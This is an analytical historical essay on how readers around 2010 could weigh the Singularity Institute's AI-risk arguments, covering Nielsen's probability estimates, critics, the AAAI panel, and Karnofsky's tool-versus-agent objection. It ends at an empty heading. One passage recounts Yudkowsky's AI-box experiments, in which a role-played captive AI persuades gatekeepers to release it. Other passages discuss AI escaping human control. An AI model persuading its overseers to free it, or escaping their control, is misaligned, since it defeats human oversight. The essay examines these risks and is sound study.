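Hibbard's deeper complaint was political. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that corporations and governments would own the most powerful machines and give them goals such as profit and military power. The Institute's guidelines left words like "good", "valid" and "mistaken" for programmers or the AI to interpret, so a rich organisation could define them to suit itself. Hibbard wanted a public movement and a government agency to regulate AI. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. Hibbard answered that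 his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, and he later drafted a regulation at the Institute's request.

None of these objections is a reason to think AI less dangerous. Hibbard wanted regulation because he was worried, and if Goertzel was right that nobody can prove an AI safe, anyone who accepted premises 1 to 5 should have worried more. Hibbard's complaint about undefined words supports premise 5, since the Institute had written a nearly book-length document on safe goals and failed to define them.

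Lay readers could check part of premise 7 by asking to see the proof. The Institute did not claim to have solved the problem. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the Institute was too small to do all the needed research but could "get the ball rolling". Only this modest claim was plausible on the published arguments alone.

### Nielsen's calculation

Someone who has judged each premise still has to combine the judgements. In January 2011, just after the period considered here, the physicist Michael Nielsen tried to do this for the Singularity as the novelist Vernor Vinge had described it. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divided it into three events. In event A, people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years. In event B, those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence. In event C, this transforms the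 world beyond recognition. Since C requires B and B requires A:

P(C) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) × P(A)

Nielsen asked how low a reasonable sceptic's estimates could go and how high a reasonable enthusiast's could go, given that even leading experts did not understand how the brain works. He did not argue for particular values. He reminded readers that people are overconfident about much simpler things. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

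| | Extreme sceptic | Moderate, low end | Moderate, high end | Extreme enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| B, if A happens | 10% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| C, if B happens | 20% | 30% | 80% | 90% |
| All three | 0.2% | 1.2% | 51% | 73% |

Nielsen thought even the extreme sceptic's estimate of one in 500 made the idea close to a serious possibility. People who called it nonsense were implying a much lower probability, and he thought they should give a deep argument for it.

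One commenter worried that this method would give respectable odds to any claim that people know very little about. Nielsen replied with a version of Bertrand Russell's teapot, orbiting Saturn. We can be almost certain that it isn't there, because very few spacecraft have gone to Saturn and their engineers would have noticed the extra weight. He argued that assigning a very low probability requires knowledge, and he didn't think anyone had comparable knowledge about AI.

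The calculation is a good reply to confident dismissal. It is much less useful as an estimate, because the ranges reflect Nielsen's sense of what is reasonable and the result is too wide to guide most decisions. Event C is a transformation that might be wonderful, so to get the probability of a disaster, a reader would have to multiply the result by the chance that the transformation goes badly, which depends on premises 2, 3 and 5.

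### How multiplying steps can mislead

Another commenter noticed that the answer depends on how many steps the author chooses to list. If someone inserts a step between B and C and gives each half the same range of 20% to 90%, the range for C, if B happens, drops to 4% to 81%, though nothing about the world has changed.

Nielsen replied that a consistent person has to give the smaller steps higher probabilities. If the chance of C given B is 20%, two equally likely steps between them must each have a probability of about 45%. He gave the example of someone who forgets this and puts four hurdles between building a human-level machine and letting it operate freely, each with a 50% chance of being cleared. That implies people would keep the machine locked up about 94% of the time, but people have kept almost no important technology locked up for long.

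The same mistake is easy to make with the Institute's premises. A reader who finds each of the seven fairly plausible, gives each 70%, and multiplies the probabilities gets 8%. But premises 6 and 7 have nothing to do with whether the danger is real, and leaving them out raises the result to 17%. Each 70% also has to be the probability of that premise if the earlier ones are true, which may be quite different from its probability alone.

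Multiplying probabilities also fails when a step isn't necessary. Nielsen's equation requires that C cannot happen without B. A commenter pointed out that machines of only human intelligence might still transform the world, because their owners could copy them in moments and run them at high speed.

There were also other routes to disaster. Hibbard's corporations and governments might give machines harmful goals on purpose, even if safe goals were easy to specify. Goertzel worried more about "nasty humans" using early AI for destruction than about a hard takeoff. Suppose that human-level machines have a 50% chance of arriving, that fast improvement then has a 20% chance, and that fast improvement would lead to disaster half the time. Multiplying gives 5%. But if slow improvement would also lead to disaster 10% of the time, that adds 4% (50% × 80% × 10%) and the total is 9%. A critic who refuted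 premise 4 completely would remove the first route and make the second more likely, leaving a risk of 5% (50% × 10%). (These figures are invented.)

Listing extra routes to disaster can mislead as easily as listing extra steps. An author who lists twenty ways for the world to end, and gives each a probability of a few per cent because it sounds possible, will reach an alarming total with very little evidence.

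### What readers could not check

Apart from the difficulty of the subject, even a patient reader in 2010 would have had trouble checking the premises because the support for them was scattered. *Creating Friendly AI* takes its theory of AI from another long document, and many of the later arguments were spread over hundreds of blog posts on rationality, evolution and ethics. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky listed his positions on the coming of AI without justifying them. In November 2010 the LessWrong user XiXiDu was still asking the Institute to publish a fuller case.

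It was also hard to tell which texts were current. Yudkowsky wrote in May 2004 that *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* should not become badly out of date until late June, then added that it had become so in two days. A critic could spend weeks on one version and find that its author had since changed his position, as partly happened to Hibbard between his first critique and his second.

Coined terms slowed readers down further. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* takes up more than 40 pages, though some entries stand for fairly simple ideas. According to Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*, a "controlled ascent" is when the AI delays a hard takeoff while its programmers catch up, and "external reference semantics" describes an AI that doesn't treat its current goals as correct by definition. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* carries a "Misleading terminology alert". Private terms also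 make outside criticism harder to find, because nobody else uses them. The difficulty continued into the next decade. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which premises he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the other statements in the first premise too "jargony" to know whether he agreed.

Formal models would have helped most with premise 4, which depends on how fast improvements get harder. A model with stated assumptions would have let an economist or a computer scientist point to the assumption they rejected. The 2010 summary lists models of AI growth as possible future research and cites a few early attempts. Without an agreed model, critics and defenders mostly argued by analogy.

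*Creating Friendly AI* advises designers to assume that they cannot forcibly constrain an AI. Many people replied that designers could keep it in a sealed computer and refuse to let it out. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested this by playing the captive AI in typed conversations with people who were sure they would not release it. He reported that he had persuaded two of them in a row, and both confirmed it. He later reported playing three more games for money, winning one and losing two. The players had agreed to keep the conversations private, and Yudkowsky never published the transcripts, so readers could not examine the arguments he used.

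If the players were honest, these AI-box experiments disprove the claim that nobody would ever give in to mere words. They don't show how easily a trained guard would give in. Yudkowsky might have found an argument that works on most people, or his opponents might have let him out because they wanted the public to take AI risk seriously. The result fits both explanations, and a transcript could have helped to distinguish them. Because readers hadn't seen the argument, they couldn't judge it on its merits and had to decide how far they trusted the players.

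## The Singularity Institute judged by its outward signs

A reader who couldn't judge the Institute's premises, or didn't have weeks to spend on them, could still look into the people behind them. By the end of 2010, that reader could spend an afternoon online and find old mailing-list messages, tax returns, a list of publications, and a heated LessWrong argument about whether Yudkowsky was putting people off the subject. The AI researchers' professional association also published an opinion on the intelligence explosion in August 2009.

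### Training and publications

Yudkowsky had no degree, and in August 2010 a commenter on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* asked what his qualifications were. Another answered that he had spent a lot of time thinking and writing about the subject and had some influential publications. The first commenter accepted that this was about all one could expect, since nobody is qualified to define friendliness mathematically before someone has done it, but said it still seemed wrong to rely so heavily on one person. Einstein never found a unified field theory, the commenter wrote, though he may have been the best bet to find one and had made comparable discoveries before. A third person replied that other sciences were a poor comparison, because too few people had yet thought seriously about Friendly AI for it to be a field.

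The publication record was thin too. In September 2011, a donor compared the Institute with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*. The Singularity Institute listed 15 papers for those three years, including one piece of software and three talks or working papers. Google Scholar showed one citation for all 15 combined. FHI's 22 leading journal articles had 59 citations, and its staff had also written 34 book chapters. Money doesn't explain the gap, since FHI had about $711,000 in the year to September 2009 and the Singularity Institute took in $628,000 in 2009.

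FHI's total is less impressive than it looks. An article on enhancing people's mental abilities had 39 of the 59 citations, and a draft of it had been online since 2006. The other 21 articles averaged about one citation each. The Singularity Institute's count left out Russell and Norvig's textbook, which had cited Yudkowsky. Even so, a reader could fairly conclude that academics hardly used the Institute's work.

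Yudkowsky's chapter on the design of general intelligence in an academic collection was weak evidence of outside recognition, because one of the collection's editors was Ben Goertzel, later the Institute's Director of Research. The Institute's largest work of the period was the Sequences, about a million words of blog posts that no journal had reviewed. LessWrong had more than a million visitors by the end of 2010, but some cranks also attract large audiences.

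Like many items on the crank checklists, these facts mostly show that the Institute worked outside universities, so a reader should not count each one as separate evidence.

### Forecasts that came due

Yudkowsky's early forecasts were better evidence, because by the end of 2010 readers could check some of them against events. In 1999 he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. In 2000 he made 2010 the target date for the Singularity, and *The Plan to Singularity* explained why 2005 would be better. In 2001 the Institute's best guess was that its own AI would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", as quoted in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022).

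In January 2002 someone on a mailing list asked Yudkowsky whether he still put the Singularity between 2008 and 2025, as he had a year earlier. His reply, *Re: When Singularity?*, gave a range of 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. He signed it as a research fellow of the Institute.

By the end of 2010 the guess of 2008 or 2010 had failed, though none of the wide ranges had run out. Suppose "probably" meant 60%. A forecaster who understood how close AI was, and who said 60%, would still be wrong 40% of the time. One without that understanding would have been wrong perhaps 99% of the time, because hardly anything in 2001 pointed to such a machine. The failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.4 and should have more than halved the odds that Yudkowsky had special insight into the timing.

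Yudkowsky had a partial excuse. The 2001 passage described the date as a guess that depended heavily on funding, and he had once written that he would need $100 million a year for a reasonable chance of success by 2005. The Institute never had 1% of that. But a forecaster also has to judge how likely the funding is.

By 2010 the Institute had become more careful. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in their summary that they did not forecast any particular time for such an AI. Yudkowsky himself now estimated one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end. That range is easier to defend than 2008 or 2010, but nobody could test it for many years.

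### Abandoned projects

The Institute had also dropped most of what it set out to build. *The Plan to Singularity* carries a note that much of it became obsolete when the Institute was founded, less than seven months after Yudkowsky announced the plan. In July 2001 the Institute launched Flare, a programming language for writing self-improving AI. Its documentation promised that Flare would solve problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". Work on Flare had stopped by April 2011 because the Institute was concentrating on Friendly AI, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a reposted encyclopedia article.

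Yudkowsky published a theory of general intelligence in 2002. By about 2005 he was advertising for programmers to work from a deeper theory that succeeded it, and thought a few brilliant people might be enough. No working system followed. The Institute then paid for some of Goertzel's research, but by September 2011 he had left and it no longer did general AI research.

The Singularity Institute's lack of an AI does little to show whether it was cautious or unable to build one. Yudkowsky wrote that in 2002 he decided not to write code until he knew it was safe. A group that took this seriously would have had no AI to show eight years later, but neither would a group that couldn't build one. The promises about Flare are more informative, because whoever wrote them was very confident in an unproven programming language.

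### Money and backers

The Institute's tax return for 2009 reported $118,803 in theft, almost a fifth of that year's revenue, and the Institute was pursuing restitution, as Reinhart noted in *SIAI—An Examination*. The theft gave donors good reason to ask who had been watching the accounts, but it was irrelevant to whether AI was dangerous.

The returns also showed that the Institute paid three salaries in 2008, totalling about $186,000, and that Yudkowsky received just under half. His pay gave him a financial reason to go on believing in the danger, though a capable programmer could probably have earned as much elsewhere in Silicon Valley.

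Rich backers counted slightly in the Institute's favour. Peter Thiel's success as an investor suggested that he was good at judging unusual projects, but not that he could judge arguments about machine intelligence. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had done more to test the claims. In February 2011 the Institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal. He found nobody and became a donor. The specialists' failure to rebut the argument would be fairly strong evidence if they had studied it, but much weaker if they were hearing it for the first time. The staff also had good reason to mention Tallinn but not any rich people who had looked into the Institute and decided not to support it.

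### What AI specialists thought

Most specialists who gave an opinion thought human-level AI was far off. According to AI Impacts, which collects such forecasts, 26 technology experts surveyed in 2005 gave a median date of 2085 for an AI that could replicate the functions of a human brain. They rated its benefits at only 5.6 out of 10. At a conference in 2006, 41% of the people who answered an informal poll thought a full simulation of human intelligence was more than 50 years away. These forecasts were good reasons to doubt Yudkowsky's early dates, but AI could still be dangerous if it arrived in 2085.

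The most authoritative opinion came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2008 its president set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", and the members included leading researchers such as Barbara Grosz, Tom Dietterich and Oren Etzioni. They conferred by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell, published their report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that August (Horvitz and Selman, 2009).

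The panel had three subgroups. One dealt with short-term problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI, and another with law and ethics. The third considered whether AI might escape human control. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The third subgroup suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable.

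This was bad news for the Institute, but the panel did not dismiss the whole subject. Its members agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the possible behavior of complex computer systems would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and Horvitz and Selman expected technical work to clarify how likely one was. It is hard to see how the panel could be confident that an intelligence explosion was unlikely if some of its members still wanted a better definition of the term.

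Horvitz and Selman reported that the panel had reviewed earlier writing about computers that design more intelligent computers, as well as research on controlling the behaviour of autonomous systems, which they compared to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They did not list what the panel had read or mention the Institute. They named Ray Kurzweil as an example of the utopian view, but for the catastrophic view they mentioned only popular novels and films about people losing control of robots. They did not discuss whether a machine without malice might harm people to get resources, or whether safe goals are hard to specify. They gave no probabilities and did not explain why the panel was sceptical. The final report was still to come, and a 2012 book reprinted the chairs' findings as an *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*.

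How far the panel's scepticism should have moved a reader depends on how closely its members had examined the argument. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a reader thought there was a 5% chance that AI was as dangerous as the Institute claimed. If specialists who had studied the argument closely would be sceptical of 95% of false warnings and 20% of true ones, their scepticism would lower the reader's estimate to 1.1%. But if they were reacting mainly to the argument's resemblance to science fiction, they might still be sceptical of 95% of false warnings but also of 70% of true ones, and the estimate would fall only to 3.7%. What Horvitz and Selman published fits the second case better.

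Like CERN, the panel had an interest in reassuring people, but its members also knew from their own work how slowly AI was advancing. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. The slow pace was a good reason to doubt that human-level AI was close.

About five years later, Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. He added that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their view, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. If the panel doubted the warnings partly because they came from outsiders, then a reader who counted both the Institute's outsider status and the panel's scepticism against the Institute was partly counting the same fact twice.

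### The charge of grandiosity

In August 2010, a graduate student writing as multifoliaterose argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* that the way Yudkowsky talked was making a catastrophe more likely. The student's main example was Yudkowsky's answer when asked what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky had replied that Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Marcello Herreshoff would have the task of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up, and Yudkowsky knew of nobody else who could do that.

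According to multifoliaterose, people could easily take this to mean that Yudkowsky's work was worth more than almost anyone else's. Even if that was true, they could not verify it, so they would think he was seeking status and lose interest in the danger he described. Most of the clever people multifoliaterose had met who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. He concluded that the Institute was doing more harm than good, and urged donors to withhold their money until its staff took more care over what they said.

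Carl Shulman had agreed that the Institute had put some people off, but thought its overall effect was positive. Vassar, as multifoliaterose understood him, thought that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be much help. Vassar's answer was a poor one, because the Institute needed specialists to check its work, and busy specialists have to use quick signs to decide what to read. But multifoliaterose was relying on his own acquaintances, and he couldn't tell how many of them would have taken the danger seriously if someone more modest had described it.

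Two days before making his most serious charge, multifoliaterose objected to Yudkowsky's reply to a doubter who had asked why so many intelligent people disagreed with the Institute if it was right. Yudkowsky told the doubter to read more of the Sequences, after which he would see that his smart friends were "not remotely close to the rationality standards of Less Wrong". multifoliaterose took this as a request to trust the Institute because its members were clever. As a counterexample, he gave Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, who left mathematics to campaign for human survival and was hopeless at politics. Others replied that Yudkowsky was claiming to be more rational, not more intelligent. This distinction doesn't help an outsider much, because rationality is even harder to check than intelligence and LessWrong was setting its own standard.

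On 19 August multifoliaterose went further. A commenter had said that Yudkowsky had a very high opinion of himself, and Yudkowsky had replied without disputing it. multifoliaterose then asked about it and got no answer. He concluded that Yudkowsky seemed to believe he was the most important person in history, or close to it. He wrote that anyone who believed this without having visibly changed humanity's fate was suffering from "extreme delusions of grandeur".

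Silence is weak evidence of such a belief, since people ignore hostile questions for many reasons. A donor who had been a visiting fellow at the Institute also read the meteorite remark more modestly, as being about who was willing to devote their life to the problem as well as who was able to. Vassar was not an expert on designing Friendly AI, the donor reasoned, so it made more sense to name him for his commitment. The donor also pointed to "The Level Above Mine", an earlier post in which Yudkowsky acknowledged that some people were more able than he was. multifoliaterose found this reassuring and added that he was now much less confident in his charge, though he still wanted an explicit denial.

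"The Level Above Mine" is good evidence that Yudkowsky did not think himself the cleverest person alive. It is weaker evidence about how important he thought he was, because a person can admit that others are cleverer and still think that nobody else is doing the work that matters most. If, as Yudkowsky warned, AI will decide humanity's future and only a handful of people are trying to make it safe, those people are extremely important. Someone who was right about the danger would therefore sound grandiose too, so the meteorite remark was weaker evidence against the warning than a comparison with Galileo is against a theory in physics. The remark was stronger evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement, because he didn't need to tell strangers that only another Eliezer Yudkowsky could replace him.

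In a note added to *Existential Risk and Public Relations* in February 2014, multifoliaterose wrote that his picture of the Institute had been somewhat unrepresentative. He still thought his concerns were legitimate, but less important than he had believed in 2010, and no longer applicable to the Institute, which had since changed. Even in 2010, a reader could have noticed that he was judging a whole organisation largely by one man's remarks.

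### Corrections, criticism and a deleted post

Some of the outward signs were unusual for a crank. Yudkowsky had publicly rejected his own early designs as lethal, and his website told people to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This was good evidence that he could change his mind about something that mattered to him, but it was also an admission that he had once been badly wrong, and a reader needed to count both. He mainly explained why his designs were unsafe, and said little about why he had expected to finish one by about 2010. The disclaimer also didn't cover the forecast of January 2002, which came just after its cutoff.

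Yudkowsky relied heavily on established science. His posts drew on mainstream probability theory and evolutionary biology, and the Institute's 2010 summary cited about two dozen other works. Unlike Gardner's cranks, who attacked the best-established theories of their day, he mostly built on such theories. But the science he cited supported some of his claims much better than others. Probability theory, for example, is very well established, but it doesn't show how quickly a machine could improve itself.

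LessWrong also tolerated criticism. multifoliaterose's posts stayed up, which he counted in the site's favour, and his three follow-ups that month have scores of 40, 28 and 20 from readers' votes. A member of the Institute's staff thanked him privately and promised that the Institute would address his points. He still thought the staff too quick to dismiss critics, and complained that readers had voted down one of his replies until the site hid it. In one of these threads, a commenter defended the Institute while conceding most of the outward signs. The commenter wrote that it looked from outside like a bad charity employing people who sounded like mad scientists, but that the Sequences and years of contact with its staff were better evidence than appearances. That is a good argument for someone who has had years of contact with the staff, but most readers had not.

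The worst sign came in July 2010, when Yudkowsky deleted a LessWrong post in which a user called Roko speculated that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist but had not helped create it. Yudkowsky thought the idea itself could harm readers and banned discussion of it. Roko left the site. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* wrote that a newcomer who read about the episode would be irrational not to suspect a cult, unless they had also seen the best of the site. Another, a long-time reader, had significantly lowered his estimate of the Institute's chances of success and seriously considered whether Yudkowsky had gone crazy. A third had decided that the affair made no sense and moved on.

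The deletion of Roko's post is weak evidence that LessWrong was hiding criticism, because the post did not attack the Institute. Multifoliaterose's posts were much more hostile and stayed up, which is fairly good evidence that the site wasn't hiding criticism. But the deletion did show that one man could remove a subject from discussion because he thought it dangerous, and anyone who treated agreement on LessWrong as evidence had to allow for that.

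### What the signs were evidence of

The table gives the profile a reader could have put together by the end of 2010. The weights are judgements, and the first three rows overlap.

| Sign | Evidence | Direction | Likely weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal training | Yudkowsky had no degree, though some colleagues did | Against | Weak on the danger, moderate on competence |
| Academic output | 15 papers in three years, with one citation when someone counted in 2011 | Against | Weak on the danger, moderate on competence |
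| Abandoned projects | Flare and several AI designs, with no working system | Against | Very weak on the danger, moderate on the ability to finish work |
| Dated forecasts | The best guess of 2008 or 2010 failed | Against | Weak on the danger, fairly strong on Yudkowsky's sense of timing |
| Backers | Thiel and, by early 2011, Tallinn | For | Weak on everything |
| Finances | Theft of $118,803 reported for 2009 | Against | None on the danger, strong for a donor |
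| Specialists' opinion | A sceptical AAAI panel, but a mention in the leading textbook | Mostly against | Moderate on the danger |
| Grandiose remarks | "Seeing the planet through to safety" | Against | Very weak on the danger, moderate for a donor |
| Corrections | Yudkowsky disowned his early work | For | Moderate on competence |
| Treatment of critics | Hostile posts stayed up, but Yudkowsky deleted Roko's | Mixed | Weak on the danger, moderate on how far to trust agreement on LessWrong |

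Most of the signs have little weight on the danger because they bear on it only through the Institute's reliability. Suppose a careful group would raise an alarm in 60% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it isn't, and a careless group would raise one half the time either way. Someone who starts with a 5% chance of danger, and thinks the group as likely to be careful as careless, should go up to 8.8% on hearing the alarm. If the outward signs had already persuaded them that the chance of the group being careful was only 10%, they should go up to 5.5%. (These figures are invented as well.)

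The outward signs have removed most of the alarm's effect on the estimate, but they haven't pushed the estimate below 5%. They matter far more to a donor, because the chance that the group is careful has fallen from 50% to 10%. If the group was the only one working on the problem, a donor might still have funded it, or might have looked for someone at Oxford instead.

To go below 5%, the reader would have needed evidence about AI itself, or about what people who understood AI thought after studying the argument. The AAAI panel came closest to providing this. A reader who wanted to rely on it had good reason to ask Horvitz or Selman what the panel had read.

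## Three outside readers who weighed argument and source

A German LessWrong user known as XiXiDu, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn each tried to judge the Institute from outside and left unusually full records of how they did it. All three looked at both the argument and the people making it.

### XiXiDu: able to follow the argument but not to judge it

In August 2010 XiXiDu asked other LessWrong users *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (XiXiDu, 2010). He wrote that he could follow much of the reasoning on the site but couldn't tell how far to believe it. The Institute's estimates seemed to support one another without resting on data, which in German he would call a castle in the air. Nobody outside had reviewed them, yet people were donating considerable sums. (The surviving text is a version he revised in January 2011. He wrote that he had left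 its conclusions unchanged.)

XiXiDu also wondered why Yudkowsky was the only fairly well-known person warning of the danger. Vernor Vinge, Robin Hanson and Ray Kurzweil were not using all their influence to warn people, and AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky had not expressed support. Educated people he knew outside LessWrong thought there were too many open questions to put this danger ahead of others. He had already believed many things that made sense but turned out to be wrong, and he asked whether he was now supposed to "just believe Eliezer Yudkowsky".

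Yudkowsky replied at length but left others to find the links, as he was busy preparing for that year's Singularity Summit. He told XiXiDu to read his debate with Hanson about how fast an AI could improve, a technical book on nanotechnology by Eric Drexler, and Yudkowsky's own posts on quantum mechanics. He said XiXiDu could not expect to judge the whole case until he had read them. Yudkowsky thought suspending judgement was unrealistic, so he advised XiXiDu to turn his doubts into a probability, use it to discount the good that a donation might do, and give to whichever cause came out best per dollar.

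Yudkowsky thought it equally unrealistic to expect peer review, because scientists would gain no prestige from working through very long arguments. As for the famous people who weren't alarmed, he wrote that good reasoning is very rare and that a single mistake can derail it.

XiXiDu accepted that a donor should support the single best cause. Someone with a hundred hungry babies and food for ten should feed ten, he wrote, because sharing the food equally would leave a hundred dead. But he wanted to know whether the danger was real, and he asked where the formulas and variables were. If someone told him that a particle collider had a 75% chance of destroying the world, he would want to know where the number came from and what independent experts thought.

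### Whether "read more" was a fair answer

XiXiDu had never come across the debate with Hanson, an important part of the argument he was judging. It was the best item on Yudkowsky's list because it included a capable opponent's case. But he had reason to complain that the Institute left its evidence scattered through thousands of posts and comments, and its supporters could hardly blame him for missing a text that it had not made easy to find.

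Reading also takes time. Yudkowsky's posts ran to about a million words, or roughly 67 hours at 250 words a minute. For someone who valued an hour at $10, that time would be worth $670, so "read more" was poor advice for a small donor considering a $50 gift. It was fair advice for another commenter, Rain, who had personally supplied more than 3% of the Institute's operating costs that year. On a budget of about $500,000, that is at least $15,000, enough to justify 67 hours of reading.

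More reading may not help someone who can't tell good arguments from bad ones. Yudkowsky wrote that if XiXiDu read enough, he would sense that the reasoning was better than anything he had seen before, follow the arguments well enough to stop worrying about casual critics, or do neither. Sensing that the reasoning is better is weak evidence that it is sound, since Velikovsky's book had also impressed Scott Alexander.

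Agreement among people who have read the posts is also weak evidence, because people who dislike a writer tend to stop reading. Suppose 1,000 people start the posts and 100 find the reasoning convincing. If 90% of those 100 finish but only 10% of the other 900 do, half of the people who finish will be convinced, compared with a tenth of those who started.

The advice to turn doubt into a probability is right, because anyone who decides whether to donate is acting on some estimate, but it doesn't supply the estimate. Suppose XiXiDu thought the argument's chance of being sound might be 1% or might be one in 100,000, and had no reason to prefer either figure. The average is about 0.5%, nearly all of which comes from the 1%, so his estimate would mostly reflect the highest probability he was willing to consider.

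Yudkowsky was probably right that few scientists would read hundreds of blog posts without pay. But they do referee journal articles unpaid, so the Institute could have had its argument peer reviewed one article at a time, as its staff were starting to attempt. His explanation made the specialists' silence count less against the argument, but it also confirmed that nobody independent had checked it, which was XiXiDu's complaint. And if one mistake can derail good reasoning, Yudkowsky's own reasoning could have gone wrong in the same way.

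A commenter gave a more useful answer in a few lines, with examples that XiXiDu could look up. The chess program Rybka was rated 3265, while Garry Kasparov's rating had peaked at 2851. A circuit designed by simulated evolution worked even though nobody understood why some of its parts were necessary. XiXiDu replied that this came much closer to what he wanted. Another commenter offered the counterexample of a program that translates and speeds up code, which can be used on itself but gains only a little speed before it stops improving. None of these examples settles how a general AI would behave, but a reader with an hour could check them and see which premise each one supports.

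XiXiDu was already a donor when he wrote all this. "I know them. I donate. I'm asking for more now," he told someone who kept referring him back to the arguments. In January 2011 he still stood by his conclusions, and by August 2012 he was keeping a list of his critical posts. Giving a little and continuing to ask for evidence was a reasonable policy for someone who couldn't judge the foundations.

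### Karnofsky's early doubts

In the same month, Karnofsky described a similar difficulty in the comments under GiveWell's post on the Singularity Summit. When he wrote the post, everything he knew about the subject came from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversations with the Institute's president, Michael Vassar. He said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths if he trusted the number. But he couldn't estimate the Institute's chance of success, except to say that success seemed very unlikely, and he thought his brain couldn't assign a low enough probability to a vague claim.

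Nick Beckstead replied that people who can't name an exact probability may still be confident that it is above, say, one in a million. They could then act on that minimum. This works if they have some reason for the minimum, and Karnofsky said he had none.

Karnofsky was also bothered that most arguments for focusing on human extinction would sound just as good regardless of the facts about the world, the proposed work or the people doing it. This is a useful test because an argument that would sound equally convincing in a world without the danger is no evidence of the danger (its likelihood ratio is 1).

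When Karnofsky interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011, he trusted his own intuitions less than the views of people he thought should know better. His evidence included both the silence of famous specialists and the views of the people he knew personally who seemed best placed to judge the Institute. Those people mostly disagreed with it for the same reasons he did.

Karnofsky wanted to see patents, publications or commercially viable inventions, because a team with rare insight should produce something that outsiders would recognise. The staff called this a fair view for an outsider and said they were trying to publish in academic journals. But they worried that releasing anything useful for building general AI would bring dangerous AI closer. He suggested harmless products such as translation software. The staff's caution fit their beliefs, but it left outsiders without the evidence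 they needed.

### Karnofsky's verdict in 2012

By May 2012, Karnofsky had decided that his objections were more than a layman's misunderstandings. He published them on LessWrong in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) and concluded that not donating to the Institute was probably better for its mission than donating.

His first objection to the argument was that a Friendly AI would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if the Institute had a proof of safety that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this. He quoted a LessWrong user, Wei Dai, who had pointed out that after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that are wrong or prove the wrong thing. Like Goertzel's doubts about proof, this objection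 applies to the Institute's remedy, not to its claim that AI is dangerous.

Karnofsky's second objection was that the Institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Both kinds of program calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to a person who decides what to do. Karnofsky thought almost all existing software worked as a tool or could easily be made to, so people should expect the same of general AI. A tool could also help its makers work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the Institute's earlier research unnecessary.

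Separately, he thought the Institute had several features of ineffective organisations, and he saw no specific evidence that its staff were suited to their task. He later recalled that its lack of impressive endorsements and achievements had strongly influenced him.

### The Institute's replies

The Institute largely accepted the organisational criticism. Luke Muehlhauser, by then its executive director, read a draft and told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but not yet clearly answered in writing. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser wrote that when he took over and phoned the Institute's advisers, most said nobody there had asked them for advice before. He was now following the kind of guidance found in a beginner's book on running non-profits. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability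 to run the organisation and had known it.

One commenter reasonably asked whether people who had ignored the basics of management might also have ignored the basics of AI. Another had seen several charities take years to learn the same lessons. If that is common, the Institute's poor management is weak evidence about its grasp of AI. Karnofsky counted Muehlhauser's frankness in the Institute's favour, because it made improvement more likely.

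Yudkowsky accepted that tools might be somewhat safer than agents, but thought the label "tool" made the problem sound easier than it was. He thought designing the mathematics of a safe tool was not much easier than designing that of a safe agent. A systems administrator described how tools become agents in ordinary work. Once a program reliably gave him the right answer, he let it act with as little human input as possible. Someone else added that people might follow a tool's complicated plans without understanding them.

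These replies show that people would have reasons to turn a tool into an agent, so it would be risky to rely on it staying a tool, though they don't show that a safe tool is impossible. Karnofsky had partly anticipated this. He argued that anyone reckless enough to release a powerful agent would also ignore research on Friendliness, so security measures would help more.

### What Karnofsky thought he had misjudged

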